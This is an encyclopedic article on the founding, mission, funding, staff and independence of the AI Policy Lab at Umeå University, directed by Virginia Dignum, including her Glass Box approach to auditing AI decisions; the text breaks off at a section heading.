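# The AI Policy Lab at Umeå University: how it was founded and how it is organized

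## Virginia Dignum's chair and research group before the lab

The AI Policy Lab, a research unit in the Department of Computing Science at Umeå University in northern Sweden, studies and advises on how laws and policies can handle AI's effects on society. The university announced the lab in January 2024, with Virginia Dignum, Professor of Responsible Artificial Intelligence, as its scientific director.

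By then, Dignum had held a chair in the department for more than five years. The research group she built worked on both software and policy. She also sat on expert panels for the EU, UNESCO and the UN before the lab existed.

### From Delft to Umeå

Dignum grew up in Portugal and first worked with AI in 1986, on a system to help plan subsidized housing in Lisbon. The system once proposed giving a family a house that was already occupied, she recalls in *Leading the way for ethical AI*, a profile by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private Swedish foundation that has partly funded the lab. She concluded that an AI system is only as good as its data. She received a doctorate in AI from Utrecht University in 2004. Two years later the Dutch research council gave her a grant to work on agent-based organisations, which are formal models of how autonomous programs ("agents") can work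 together under shared roles and rules. By 2017 she was at Delft University of Technology.

The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) brought Dignum to Sweden. WASP started in 2015 and funds basic research, doctoral training and the recruitment of professors, aiming to put Sweden at the international forefront of those fields. According to Umeå University's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* (2018), it had a total budget of more than SEK 3.5 billion and aimed to add more than 50 professors and more than 300 PhDs. The programme has since grown. Linköping University reports funding of SEK 6.2 billion, including SEK 4.9 billion from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, and says the programme will run until at least 2031.

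Dignum was one of the first professors WASP recruited, and she kept an affiliation with Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. At Umeå she set up a group called Social and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. It had four members in October 2018, and the university expected it to grow to about twelve in the following years. Her chair was in computing science, but she said at the time that AI was no longer purely an engineering or computing discipline, and that she hoped to bring in the humanities and social sciences.

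### How the group came to be called "Responsible AI"

The group changed its name within a year. A job notice on the website of the ILLC, a logic institute in Amsterdam, advertised two permanent posts in "the Responsible AI group" under Dignum (*Two Lectureships / Associate Professorships on Responsible AI, Umea (Sweden)*, deadline 20 August 2019).

Dignum's own title took longer to change. In June 2019 the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation still called her Professor of Social and Ethical Artificial Intelligence in *Wallenberg Foundations Launch Initiative for Humanistic and Social Scientific Research in AI* (2019), as did Hansson in *Virginia Dignum elected to the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences*, a university news item on her 2020 election. By the academic year 2021–22, when she held a fellowship in England, Loughborough University's *Professor Virginia Dignum* gave her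 title as Professor of Responsible Artificial Intelligence.

She was already using the phrase at Delft. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) used it for an approach to design based on accountability, responsibility and transparency. Accountability means that one can derive the grounds for a decision, including the moral values the system took into account, from the algorithms and data behind it. Responsibility requires a clear chain linking the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed to it. Transparency means people can inspect the algorithms and the data and find out where the data came from.

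Her use of "responsibility" shifted afterwards. The 2017 paper was mostly about machines that face moral dilemmas, such as a self-driving car that must put either its passenger or a pedestrian at risk. It compared four ways of settling such a case:

- a person decides;
- the surroundings prevent the dilemma from arising, as on a road whose infrastructure controls the cars;
- the machine reasons about right and wrong by itself;
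- the machine picks at random.

In 2017, Dignum wrote that a machine that decides for itself could be called responsible but not accountable, because it caused the outcome but could not answer for it. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019), which she co-wrote with Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, defined Responsible AI as a matter of human responsibility for how intelligent systems develop. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dignum wrote more bluntly that the term does not mean handing responsibility to machines and so releasing people from it. She held that developers and organisations answer for what their systems do and for the decision to use AI at all. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise describes her as asking developers and users to take responsibility for their systems.

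The 2022 paper describes AI systems as tools "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users", yet acknowledges in the next sentence that they may act autonomously and learn. An owner can be responsible for behaviour that nobody foresaw, but it is hard to see how the owner controlled it. Dignum replies that designers must explicitly build in accountability, which makes control something they have to achieve.

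The later definition also gives a computing group a reason to study policy, because if the people and organisations around a system bear the responsibility, research has to cover them too. Dignum calls AI a "socio-technical ecosystem" and asks who decides which problems it should address and which data it should learn from. In 2022 she counted more than 600 sets of AI recommendations, guidelines and strategies, and observed that their publishers agreed on the need for principles but differed widely on what the principles meant in practice.

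### The research programme and the Glass Box

The group's Umeå University web page, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, lists four research topics. The first, AI governance, is the only one that is policy research in the ordinary sense. It covers the ethical, legal and economic questions that autonomous agents raise, and how to regulate what they do. The second, the systems engineering of AI, is about writing maintainable software that keeps to moral and legal values. The third, the formal analysis of social interaction, concerns how social structures and norms affect agents that differ from one another and act independently. The fourth is teamwork between people and agents, including how they negotiate and come to trust each other.

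In its Glass Box work, the group combined the technical and policy sides of its research. Outsiders often cannot inspect the inside of an AI system because the model may be too complex to explain, the owner may have trade secrets to protect, or disclosing the data may breach somebody's privacy. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore proposed checking a system's inputs and outputs without examining its internal workings.

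The first of the method's two stages is interpretation, in which people decide what a value means in a particular setting and write it down in increasing detail. They turn the value into norms, and each norm into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. A norm relates to its value as "X counts as Y in context C", and a requirement relates to its norm as "X is done for the sake of Y".

The paper's example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. After talking to those affected, the designers might agree that, from the customer's point of view, privacy is respected if customers reveal only personal information that the tax agency already has. This leads to the requirement that no other personal data may enter the system.

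Fairness is harder because it can mean at least three things here. A decision can be fair between the bank and a customer, fair between one customer and another, or fair over time, meaning the bank does not change its policy overnight without warning. Each meaning needs its own norms. For fairness between bank and customer, the paper suggests that the bank should grant a loan if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income. For fairness between customers, it suggests that those in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes no more than $100 apart, should get the same answer on loans that differ by no more than $5,000.

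In the second stage, observation, an observer checks the system against these requirements by formal verification, by simulation or by monitoring it in use. Suppose a customer's payments would come to 25% of income and the system refuses the loan. An observer who sees only the application and the answer can tell that the system has broken the 30% norm. If the payments came to 35%, either decision would comply, because the norm only forbids refusals below 30%. The observer can then use the links recorded in the first stage to trace the requirements back to the values, and say in which context, and under which interpretation, the system was fair.

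How well this works depends on the norm. The 30% rule is cheap to check because each application can be judged alone. Equal treatment of similar customers means comparing many applications, and a check of every new decision against all earlier ones soon becomes very inefficient. The limits can also be too tight or too loose. The paper considers a rule that mortgage interest may never exceed 1.5 times the central bank's rate:

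mortgage rate ≤ 1.5 × central bank rate

This is workable in normal times, but if the central bank's rate falls to zero, the bank may charge no interest at all. A rule that adds two to the central bank's rate avoids this, but may guarantee little fairness.

The choice of norms can also reintroduce bias. If the bank compares customers by their expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs over temporary staff. A Glass Box can establish that a system follows a stated reading of fairness, but people must still debate whether that reading is a good one. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept this and present their figures as illustrations. Their 2019 proposal was a sketch that used a hypothetical mortgage bank and left a full formal language for the requirements and working implementations to later research.

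The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation funded a project on this work from January 2019 to December 2024, according to Umeå University's *AI Glass Box*. In 2021 the group advertised a postdoctoral position to extend the method to automated decision-making. WASP said the aim was to check whether such decisions agree with human rights and democratic principles. ILLC's *Two postdoctoral positions in responsible AI, Umea (Sweden)* also advertised a second position, on democracy, participation and AI.

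The first paper already addressed policy. It was modelled on the audits, contracts and monitoring that societies use to deal with opaque companies, and it called for standards and legislation to enforce such tools. The group also had a project directly on politics from September 2019 to September 2023. ILLC's *PhD student position on "AI implications for democracy and self-determination", Umea (Sweden)* described its subject as the impact of AI systems on self-determination and on democratic processes and values.

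### Directing WASP-HS

In June 2019 Dignum also took on a national role. Two Wallenberg family foundations launched WASP-HS, a sister programme to WASP for the humanities and social sciences, with up to SEK 660 million in funding over ten years. It was set up to study the ethical, economic, social and legal aspects of the change that AI brings, and its effects on the labour market. The plan was for a graduate school of up to 70 doctoral students, at least ten new research teams and twelve visiting professors. WASP describes the two programmes as independent and parallel, in close dialogue.

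Umeå University hosted WASP-HS, and Dignum was the programme's research director from the start. The Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation named her presence at Umeå as one of the main reasons for basing the programme there. The role gave her influence over Swedish research on AI and society well beyond her own group, less than a year after the university had announced her chair.

The date she stepped down is less clear. Lund University's *Management Team WASP-HS, appointed member 2019-2024* lists her as chair of the management team in an entry for 2021, and she was still director during the Loughborough fellowship of 2021–22. Umeå University's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program* records that Christofer Edling, a sociologist at Lund University, had the post by March 2025.

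### Advising governments before 2024

Dignum was already advising the EU when she arrived in Umeå. In 2018 the European Commission appointed her to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members were to draw up guidelines and recommendations for Europe's AI strategy. They met ministers and political leaders from more than 20 countries that year. Dignum chaired panel discussions at the meetings and called it a big challenge to get so many experts to agree on something governments could use.

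She later joined the World Economic Forum's council on AI and the Global Partnership on AI, and led work on guidance about AI and children for UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum*, her staff page, also lists her as a member of UNESCO's High-Level Expert Group on the implementation of its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. UNESCO adopted the Recommendation in November 2021 and says the group helps develop tools and methods for putting it into practice. The staff page gives no date for her membership, but the university already mentioned her UNESCO role when it announced the lab.

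On 26 October 2023 she became a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which was to propose ways of governing AI internationally. Umeå University's *Virgina Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023) described her as the only Swedish representative among the 38 experts. The body came directly under the Office of the Secretary-General. These were personal appointments, but with 38 members in one group and 52 in another, the membership lists don't show how much influence she had. The appointments do show that governments and international bodies were asking for her advice more than five years before the lab opened.

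The group also included policy in its descriptions of itself. In August 2020, in ILLC's *PhD student position & research engineer position on responsible AI, Umeå (Sweden)*, it mentioned "frequent interaction with policymakers" as one of the ways it worked towards the ethical use of AI. Its web page, which the university last revised on the day of the UN appointment, gave support for policymakers more prominence by including it in the opening statement of the group's purpose.

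## The 2024 launch, the lab's mission and its funding

### The launch announcement

Umeå University (2024) announced the lab on 18 January, when several AI regulations, including the EU AI Act, were still in development. In the announcement, Dignum, the lab's scientific director, said that AI already supports important decisions in areas from medical diagnosis to credit and grant applications. She said the lab would study how AI policies and social change affect each other, so that policies respond to society's needs and values.

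The announcement contained five promises. The lab would:

1. offer short-term fellowships to Umeå researchers from different faculties;
2. take on permanent research staff;
3. give expert advice on regulations and compliance;
4. hold workshops, seminars and training programmes for policymakers, researchers and the public;
5. serve as a hub where researchers from different disciplines work together and build a network.

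The university set no numbers, deadlines or budget for any of these promises. A couple of fellows and a short seminar series would arguably fulfil promises 1 and 4. Promise 3 is harder to check because the university did not say who would receive the advice. Promise 2 is the largest commitment because the university must keep paying permanent staff after a grant ends.

In the profile by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, Dignum predicted that the lab would be "a key player in the global debate on AI". Her team also wanted decision makers to answer for their decisions and for the systems they develop and operate, which follows from her definition of Responsible AI.

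### How the wording changed

Umeå University used the same paragraph about the lab in *Staff scientist position with a focus on democratic and power-equitable AI*, a job notice that closed in February 2025, and ten months later in another notice, *Project coordinator, AI Policy Lab*. In it, the university commits the lab to research and "actionable policy insights" that support the ethical and responsible governance of AI, in collaboration with academia, industry and government. It describes the lab's mission as a fair and sustainable approach to AI development, with "equitable outcomes across sectors".

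In February 2025 the lab also introduced itself to the UN, which had asked for comments on a planned scientific panel on AI. In *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025) wrote that the lab's mission is to offer expert analysis of AI's consequences to people who make policy, to business leaders and to the wider public. They described the lab as "non-profit, non-partisan, and non-lobbying".

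The biggest change from January 2024 is the shift from advice on compliance, which helps people follow existing rules, to "policy insights", which can also concern what the rules should be. At the launch, the university wanted to reach policymakers, researchers and the public, and a year later the lab also treated companies as both partners and an audience. The fellowships appear in neither of the 2025 mission statements.

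Some of this probably reflects the intended readers. In late 2025, Umeå University's job notice *PhD student in Computing Science with focus on AI Policy* described the lab to applicants as an "interdisciplinary research group" and didn't mention its advisory work. By May 2026, the lab's home page, *Pioneering Research in and for AI Policy*, emphasized "pioneering, fundamental research". Doctoral applicants and UN officials need to know different things about the lab, so the absence of fellowships from a job notice doesn't mean that the lab had given them up.

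### Research on policy and advice to policymakers

Research on AI policy tries to find out how a law came about, whether organisations follow it, and how it affects the people it covers. Researchers choose the question, publish their methods, and may conclude that there is too little evidence to answer it. Advice starts from a decision that somebody else has to make, often by a fixed date. Suppose a government is considering whether to make banks audit their automated credit decisions. A researcher could spend three years measuring whether such audits reduce unfair refusals, but an adviser has to recommend for or against the rule before the vote, weighing values as well as facts.

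The AI Policy Lab combines research and policy work in the same jobs. In early 2025, Umeå University sought a staff scientist to lead studies of AI architectures and their social and political implications, turn the findings into recommendations, and help define the lab's "positions on key issues". On its home page, the lab describes its work as research "in and for" AI policy. It aims to respond quickly to immediate problems while also reflecting on long-term directions.

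Dignum does both because she believes research has to reach policymakers. At the launch she argued that society needs research on AI governance to anticipate and manage AI's impact. In June 2025 the lab held a session with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, on closing the gap between research and policy implementation. According to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the organisers wanted governance to rest on evidence and to serve society's needs rather than purely economic interests. Dignum argued there that human choices and values shape AI, so it is not an inevitable force like the weather.

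However, researchers who have publicly recommended a rule have a stake in later finding that it works, and a lab with official positions has a stake in defending them. The staff scientist notice does not separate research from advice, since the person who leads the study also helps write the position. On the other hand, advisers who did the research themselves should know its weak points best.

### Where the money comes from

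Dignum's professorship, her personal research and the lab have been funded separately, although much of the money comes from the same family of foundations.

The chair is the oldest of the three. WASP recruited Dignum in 2018, and WASP (2024) still described her as a "WASP-recruited Wallenberg Chair in AI" after the lab opened. Neither WASP nor the university has published what the chair costs.

Umeå University and the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation both state that the foundation has partly funded the lab. Neither has published the amount, length or conditions of the grant, or said who pays the rest. The foundation awarded more than SEK 2.5 billion in grants in 2025, but that total does not show the lab's share. In December 2025, the university advertised for a coordinator to manage the lab's budget with the director, along with EU-funded research projects.

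Dignum's own award is better documented. Umeå University's *SEK 108 million to basic research from Wallenberg Scholars* (26 March 2024) announced that she and five colleagues had received Wallenberg Scholar grants. The university did not publish her individual share, but an equal split would give each of them SEK 18 million over five years. That is also the maximum for theoretical subjects; the maximum for experimental subjects is SEK 20 million. A Scholar may receive a five-year extension, according to WASP.

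It is unclear how much of this award, if any, pays for the lab. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's profile states that Dignum heads the lab "as a Wallenberg Scholar", which suggests a close link. But *The future of AI*, the foundation's page on her research as a Scholar, does not mention the lab. It describes work on theories, models and tools that help developers control a system's behaviour, measure its social impact and verify that it keeps to ethical principles. The dates also suggest two separate grants, because the university announced the foundation's support for the lab two months before it announced the award, though the foundation may have made both decisions earlier.

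Umeå University describes the Scholar programme as funding for basic research, which it defines as a search for new knowledge "without immediate application in mind". The lab's studies could fit that description, but advice on how to comply with a regulation would fit it badly.

Some Wallenberg money reaches the lab's work through an affiliate. Jason Tucker, an adjunct associate professor at the lab, leads a project on the politics of AI in healthcare with funding from WASP-HS, according to Umeå University's *Jason Tucker*. He is also a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies. His WASP-HS funding predates the lab. In *Who is Deciding the Future Role of AI in Healthcare*, Tucker (2024) reported a project grant for 2021–2026. At the time, he led the project from Malmö University under a different title. The amount of funding for his project is not public.

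This grant is not income for the lab, but the two overlap in published work. Lund University's record for *Roadmap for AI Policy Research* (Dignum, Régis and colleagues, 2025) links it to Tucker's project, though he was only one of its 30 authors. The link does not establish that WASP-HS paid for the whole document. According to the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation's *12 humanities and social science projects in AI and autonomous systems*, WASP-HS gets its money from that foundation and the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation, both sister foundations of the lab's funder.

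### The postdoc shared with an EU project

The lab's only documented cost-sharing with a funder outside the Wallenberg family involves COMFORT, an EU project that is building an AI system to support doctors who treat prostate and kidney cancer. The European Cancer Patient Coalition, one of the partners, lists a budget of about EUR 5.9 million from April 2023 to March 2027. Two days before the lab's launch, Umeå University (2024) reported that Dignum and her colleague Lili Jiang would receive EUR 729,000 of EU money for their part, roughly 12% of that budget. Dignum would also receive just over EUR 161,000 for ELIAS, an EU project on AI and sustainability.

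Both grants came from calls for proposals in 2022, before the lab existed. BHT, a Berlin university of applied sciences, lists Umeå's Responsible AI group as a COMFORT partner. The EUR 729,000 is therefore not a grant to the lab.

Umeå University linked COMFORT to the AI Policy Lab in November 2025, when it advertised a job that the two would fund together, *Post-doctoral researcher (2 years) in Computer Science with focus on AI trustworthiness*. It did not say how they would divide the cost. The researcher would first model the trustworthiness of medical AI, focusing on fairness and privacy, and then connect the results to AI governance and policy. The job was to start in February 2026 and last two years, ending about ten months after COMFORT. The lab may have planned to fund those last ten months, but the university did not state this.

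The following spring the university advertised a very similar job, *Staff scientist in Computer Science with focus on AI trustworthiness modeling*. This time COMFORT was the only funder, with no contribution from the lab, and the contract was to end with the project on 31 March 2027. The job no longer included a governance phase. These changes suggest that the first plan fell through, but the university has not said whether it filled the original post. The November notice is evidence that the lab had money it was prepared to spend on a researcher, but it does not prove that the lab spent any.

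### Is the lab independent?

Of the three labels in the UN submission, "non-lobbying" is the hardest to assess. A unit inside a public university is naturally non-profit, and none of the lab's known funders is a political party. Whether the lab is non-lobbying depends on what counts as lobbying. In a December 2024 job notice, reposted by ResearchTweet, the university sought a staff scientist to engage with governments, NGOs and industry partners "to advocate for and disseminate responsible AI governance insights". This work isn't lobbying if the word means pressing the interests of a paying client, but it comes close if the word covers any organised attempt to influence policy.

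Dignum is also a senior advisor to the Wallenberg Foundations, according to her staff page at Umeå University, and the Swedish version of the page specifies that she advises on AI policy. The Wallenberg Foundations are a group that includes the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which pays her lab to study the same subject.

This could lead the lab's researchers to avoid conclusions that would be awkward for the foundation or for companies connected with it. The foundation's first endowment, in 1917, included shares in SEB, then called Stockholms Enskilda Bank, which K. A. Wallenberg chaired. Banks have an interest in how governments regulate automated credit decisions, which Dignum used as an example at the launch. An adviser could also steer the foundations towards her own field, or even her own lab. There is no evidence that either has happened, and no public account of whether the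 foundations pay her for the advice or whether she has any say over grants.

Several safeguards reduce the risk. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Wallenberg Scholars* states that Scholars can use their grants for research for five years without restrictions. Dignum can therefore pursue an unwelcome question without asking the foundation first, although the chance of an extension gives any Scholar some reason to stay on good terms with it. Four or five international experts also reviewed each application. Dignum's advisory role is public, and ELLIIT, a Swedish research network in information technology, lists both that role and her leadership of the lab in its biography of her.

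Tucker's healthcare research is slight evidence that Wallenberg money does not rule out criticism of business. In his 2024 brief, Tucker warned that adopting AI would lock public healthcare into long-term reliance on the private sector, and called for "clear red lines". But he wrote it at Malmö under a WASP-HS grant, so it is weak evidence of how freely the lab can criticize business under its own grant.

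The free-use rule covers Dignum's personal award. The main gap is that the foundation has published no such terms for its support of the lab. The lab's own advice to the UN is a fair standard for judging its funding. Dignum and colleagues recommended that any funding from member states for the new UN bodies come in smaller, diversified contributions to avoid dependency, and that those choosing the scientific panel deal openly with conflicts of interest. The lab has disclosed its main known funder and its director's advisory role, but outsiders can't judge how dependent it is without a breakdown of its income.

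### The announcements as evidence

The university is a reliable source on whom it appointed as director, and both parties to the grant, the university and the foundation, confirm that it exists. They are much weaker sources on the lab's work. Their agreement there adds little, because the foundation's profile repeats the launch plans in nearly the same words, down to the workshops and seminars, and Dignum is the only person quoted in either text.

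Most of the launch announcement is also in the future tense, and the university could have published it before hiring anyone. It records the date and wording of the five promises. For promise 2, a notice for a permanent job with a start date is better evidence than the announcement, and a signed contract would be better still. For promise 3, the best evidence would come from the people who received the advice.

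## Staff, affiliates and the lab's place in the university

The AI Policy Lab is a small unit in Umeå University's Department of Computing Science. In November 2026, the university's *Staff at Computing Science* listed about 180 people, eight of whom have a documented link to the lab: the director, two staff scientists, a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student, an adjunct associate professor and two coordinators. The lab's company profile in Populer's *AI Policy Lab @Umeå University* gives a similar size of 2–10 employees.

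Only four of the eight mention the lab in their staff-list entries: Dignum, the staff scientist Petter Ericson, and the coordinators Tatyana Sarayeva and Viktoriia Movchan. The others give the affiliation on personal pages or on papers. *AI first to purpose first*, a 2025 paper that appears on the lab's home page, gives the affiliation for all five authors: Dignum, Rachele Carli, Ericson, Tatjana Titareva and Jason Tucker.

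The entries on the staff list are not always up to date. Dignum's still describes her as a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, although by 2025 a biography by TU Wien, a university in Vienna, referred to that membership in the past tense. An entry is good evidence that someone still had a place in the department, but weaker evidence of what they did there.

### Researchers and adjuncts

Ericson is "a computer scientist by training", according to *Petter Ericson*, his contributor page at the online magazine Tech Policy Press. He studies how AI technologies affect society, and how those technologies and policies change each other. Umeå University's *Petter Ericson* lists his earlier work, including papers from 2013 onwards on automata and formal languages, which are mathematical ways to describe structured data, and several papers on music. He and Dignum were co-authors on a 2023 conference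 paper, so they had worked together before the lab opened.

Titareva, the other staff scientist, researches AI in education, policy, leadership and governance. According to Umeå University's *Tatjana Titareva*, she was a fellow three times at the policy clinics of the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, and has done research on AI in education with UNESCO and the OECD. Digital Watch identified her as the lab's staff scientist in June 2025.

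Carli is a postdoctoral researcher. She studies the social, legal and ethical effects of highly interactive AI, especially how contact with such systems affects people's susceptibility to deception and manipulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Rachele Carli*. In March 2026, Umeå University's *Rachele Carli* listed her group as Responsible AI and did not mention the lab. It also linked her to a project on trustworthy decision support for the energy company Umeå Energi, which runs from September 2025 to September 2027.

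Bertilla Fabris, a doctoral student, works on public healthcare. According to Umeå University's page *Bertilla Fabris*, she uses agent-based modelling instead of machine learning or generative AI. In such a model, each simulated person or organisation follows its own rules, and the researcher observes how they interact. A model of a clinic might show that a booking rule that suits every doctor still produces long queues. Fabris uses her simulations to find inefficiencies and improve the regulation of critical healthcare. She listed the lab as her affiliation on an article about fair allocation, which was on the lab's home page by May 2026.

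Tucker's main job is at the Institute for Futures Studies. In February 2025 he signed the lab's submission to the UN as an adjunct associate professor, and he was still on the department's staff list in November 2026. He studies AI in health, the global politics of AI, citizenship and human rights, and previously worked on law and policy reform for the UN and civil society. He also runs two of the lab's most visible activities. Umeå University lists him as chair of the Global AI Policy Research Network, which the lab runs with Mila, and as editor-in-chief of AIPEX, the lab's series of policy papers and commentary.

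The record for Maja Fjaestad, the other adjunct, is less clear. In the UN submission, Dignum and colleagues listed her as an adjunct associate professor at the lab, with the note "contributed up until late 2024". This could mean that she left the lab then, or only that she stopped working on the document. The second reading fits the later record better, since in August 2026 Umeå University's page *Maja Fjaestad* still listed her as affiliated with the department, though without a job title, and credited her as an author of a new UN submission that year. But she was not on the November staff list, so her affiliation may have ended by then.

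Fjaestad brought government experience that nobody else at the lab is known to have. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Maja Fjaestad*, she has been Sweden's state secretary for healthcare and has worked at the European Commission. She is now senior advisor to the president of Karolinska Institutet, a medical university, and describes herself as "also connected to Umeå University".

### The job notices

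Between December 2024 and December 2025, the university advertised at least four jobs at the lab, not counting the November 2025 postdoctoral job that the lab and COMFORT were to fund together.

| Job | Deadline | Terms | Required background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff scientist, AI policy and governance | 15 January 2025 | Full-time | PhD in public policy, law, AI ethics, political science or a related field |
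| Staff scientist, democratic and power-equitable AI | 7 February 2025 | Permanent, 80% | PhD in computing science or AI, or equivalent |
| Doctoral student, AI policy and climate risk narratives | 21 November 2025 | Full-time for four years | Computing science or equivalent, with experience in climate research, science communication, participatory methods or policy analysis |
| Project coordinator | 26 December 2025 | Permanent, full-time | Relevant master's degree and several years of project management |

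The notices for the two staff scientist jobs listed much the same duties, but one scientist would track laws and institutions and the other the technology.

For the second job, Umeå University wanted research on how to design and deploy AI so that users, workers and the people whose data a system uses gain more "participation, power, and influence". For example, a warehouse could let its workers inspect and change the rules a program uses to assign their shifts. Applicants needed a PhD in computing or the equivalent, and familiarity with critical studies of AI and analyses of power.

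Titareva and Ericson probably hold these two posts, although the university's staff pages do not link either of them to a notice. Titareva's research matches the policy job, and she had the title of staff scientist less than four months after its advertised starting date of 1 March 2025. Ericson has the computing background for the other job, and in 2024 he published in *tripleC*, a journal subtitled "Communication, Capitalism & Critique". That job's advertised starting date, 10 February, was only three days after the application deadline, which would have suited someone already in Umeå much better than an applicant from abroad, though the notice allowed another date by agreement.

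The doctoral student would use simulations, data-driven models and generative AI to help policymakers deal with climate change. The work includes comparing the effects of different climate policies and developing interactive stories that explain the risks to the public. Umeå University named three project leaders: Tucker for the lab, Pedro Sanches for the Department of Informatics, and Dignum for Computing Science. Informatics belongs to the Faculty of Social Sciences, so the post spans faculties, as the launch announcement had promised the lab's work would. The student was to start in January 2026, but the November staff list includes no doctoral student with this topic. Fabris is unlikely to be the student because her research is on healthcare.

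The last notice shows most clearly how the lab is run. According to Umeå University, the coordinator leads the work "together with the director". Besides handling the budget and EU projects, the coordinator manages internships, designs calls for projects, helps organise summits and workshops, and assists with communication. The university preferred applicants who could propose new ways to structure and manage projects, which suggests that the lab was still developing its procedures almost two years after the launch.

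The lab had two coordinators in November 2026. It probably already had one when it advertised the job, because the notice listed a "project coordinator" among the new employee's future colleagues. Movchan's background matches the job more closely. Umeå University's *Viktoriia Movchan* describes a career in IT consulting and knowledge management, leading projects across several functions in large organisations. Sarayeva has degrees in cultural management, disaster risk management and digital humanities, according to Umeå University's *Tatyana Sarayeva*. She also supports the lab's research and is interested in climate communication and narrative methods, which are close to the subject of the doctoral project. The university has not stated which of them has the permanent post.

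### Fellowships and permanent staff

The launch announcement promised permanent research staff, and the lab has made progress on this. The university advertised a permanent research post within about a year, and two people now work at the lab as staff scientists. That title alone does not prove that both are permanent, because the university also used it in a separate spring 2026 notice for a temporary job funded only by COMFORT. ResearchTweet's repost of the policy notice gave only the working hours and starting date, not whether the job was permanent.

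There is less evidence for the fellowships. Umeå University's *Will university teachers become obsolete in times of AI?* (May 2025) described Elin Kvist of the Department of Sociology as an "AI policy lab fellow". She had written an article for AIPEX on how generative AI affects the role of university teachers. The lab therefore had at least one fellow from outside computing, but the length of her fellowship and the number of other fellows are not public.

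According to the lab's company profile, the scheme would let researchers from any faculty share a space at the lab during an "internal sabbatical", a break from their usual duties, or while working on a micro-project. The coordinator's calls for projects may be a way to select them. The lab also planned weekly seminars open to everyone, but the profile is written in the future tense, so it is not evidence that they took place. Judging by their room numbers, Dignum, Titareva, Fabris and both coordinators have offices in the same part of the computing building, while Ericson and Carli work in other parts.

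### The department, the Responsible AI group and TAIGA

The lab has its own name, director and staff, but its jobs belong to the Department of Computing Science. The department's administrative manager, Mikael Lindbäck, was the contact for the coordinator job. The climate student will receive a doctorate in computing science and may spend up to a fifth of their working time on department duties, usually teaching. This arrangement gives the lab administrative support and lets its students earn doctorates, but it also ties recruitment to a technical department. A political scientist could apply for the policy job but would have struggled to meet the entry requirements for the doctoral post.

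The lab is harder to separate from Dignum's older Responsible AI group. Carli belongs to both. The university called the lab an "interdisciplinary research center" in the news item on Kvist and an "interdisciplinary research group" in the doctoral notice six months later. No formal decision separating the two units appears on the public pages about them, although the university may have one in its internal records.

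The lab has not fully replaced the Responsible AI group. On the November staff list, Julian Alfredo Mendez, a doctoral candidate, and Themis Dimitra Xanthopoulou, a postdoctoral researcher, placed themselves in the group and did not mention the lab. Xanthopoulou studies AI transparency and combines knowledge from research and policy, which would fit the lab's mission equally well, so the division between the lab and the group does not follow research subject. It may depend on which grant pays for a post, or just on how people describe themselves.

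Without a clear boundary between the lab and the group, it is hard to tell which work is the lab's. Umeå University lists papers by Ericson, Carli, Tucker and Dignum on the group's web page, including some that carry the lab's name. The page was last revised in October 2023 but includes papers from 2025, so the university's publication database probably fills in the list automatically. A paper may appear there only because one of its authors is a member of the group. Adding up the two units' output would count some papers twice, and an affiliation on a paper does not show whose money or staff time went into it.

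TAIGA, the university's Centre for Transdisciplinary AI, is easier to tell apart from the lab because it covers a much wider field. Researchers register as associates and choose from eight focus areas, including art, education, medicine and management. The coordinators come from departments as different as law, physiology and architecture, according to Umeå University's *TAIGA Associates*. In August 2025 the associates included people from other universities and countries, but only Tucker gave the AI Policy Lab as an affiliation. He had registered for two areas: the critical, ethical, legal and social study of AI, and understanding and explaining AI.

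The two units nevertheless have close staff ties. Frank Dignum has held a separate chair in socially aware AI at Umeå since 2019, according to Umeå University's *Frank Dignum*. He directed TAIGA when he co-wrote the lab's submission to the UN in February 2025. By November 2026, the staff list described Loïs Vanhée, a researcher in the same department, as TAIGA's co-director. TAIGA's project manager also works in that department. These ties do not make the lab part of TAIGA, and the job notices name only the department as the lab's host.

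### How far the lab depends on Dignum

Dignum is the lab's director and senior professor, and much of its funding comes through her. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation describes her as leading the lab as a Wallenberg Scholar, an award given to individuals. Applicants for the staff scientist and coordinator jobs had to send their questions to her. The November staff list shows no deputy director.

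She also has many duties elsewhere. In 2024, the lab's first year, she was programme chair of AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents, and ethics chair of AAAI, a major AI conference. By 2025, according to TU Wien, she chaired the technology policy council of the ACM, a computing society, and co-chaired an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, an engineering society. She sat on expert groups at UNESCO and the OECD and was a visiting fellow at the IWM, a research institute in Vienna. Umeå University also still lists her association with Delft. These positions give the lab contacts that a unit of eight people could hardly build by itself, but the contacts are largely hers, and the positions take time she could otherwise spend on the lab.

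Some of the work has moved to other people. Tucker runs the network and AIPEX, and he was the contact for the doctoral post. Dignum was first author of the lab's 2025 submission to the UN, but Titareva was first author in 2026, followed by Carli and Tucker. The coordinators can take over much of the daily management.

If Dignum left, any staff with permanent contracts would still have jobs at the university, but the lab might not survive. It would need a new director and probably new funding. Tucker, the most obvious successor on the policy side, is an adjunct whose main job is at another institute.

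## What the lab has produced: policy advice, summits and a research network

### Advice to the UN on a scientific panel

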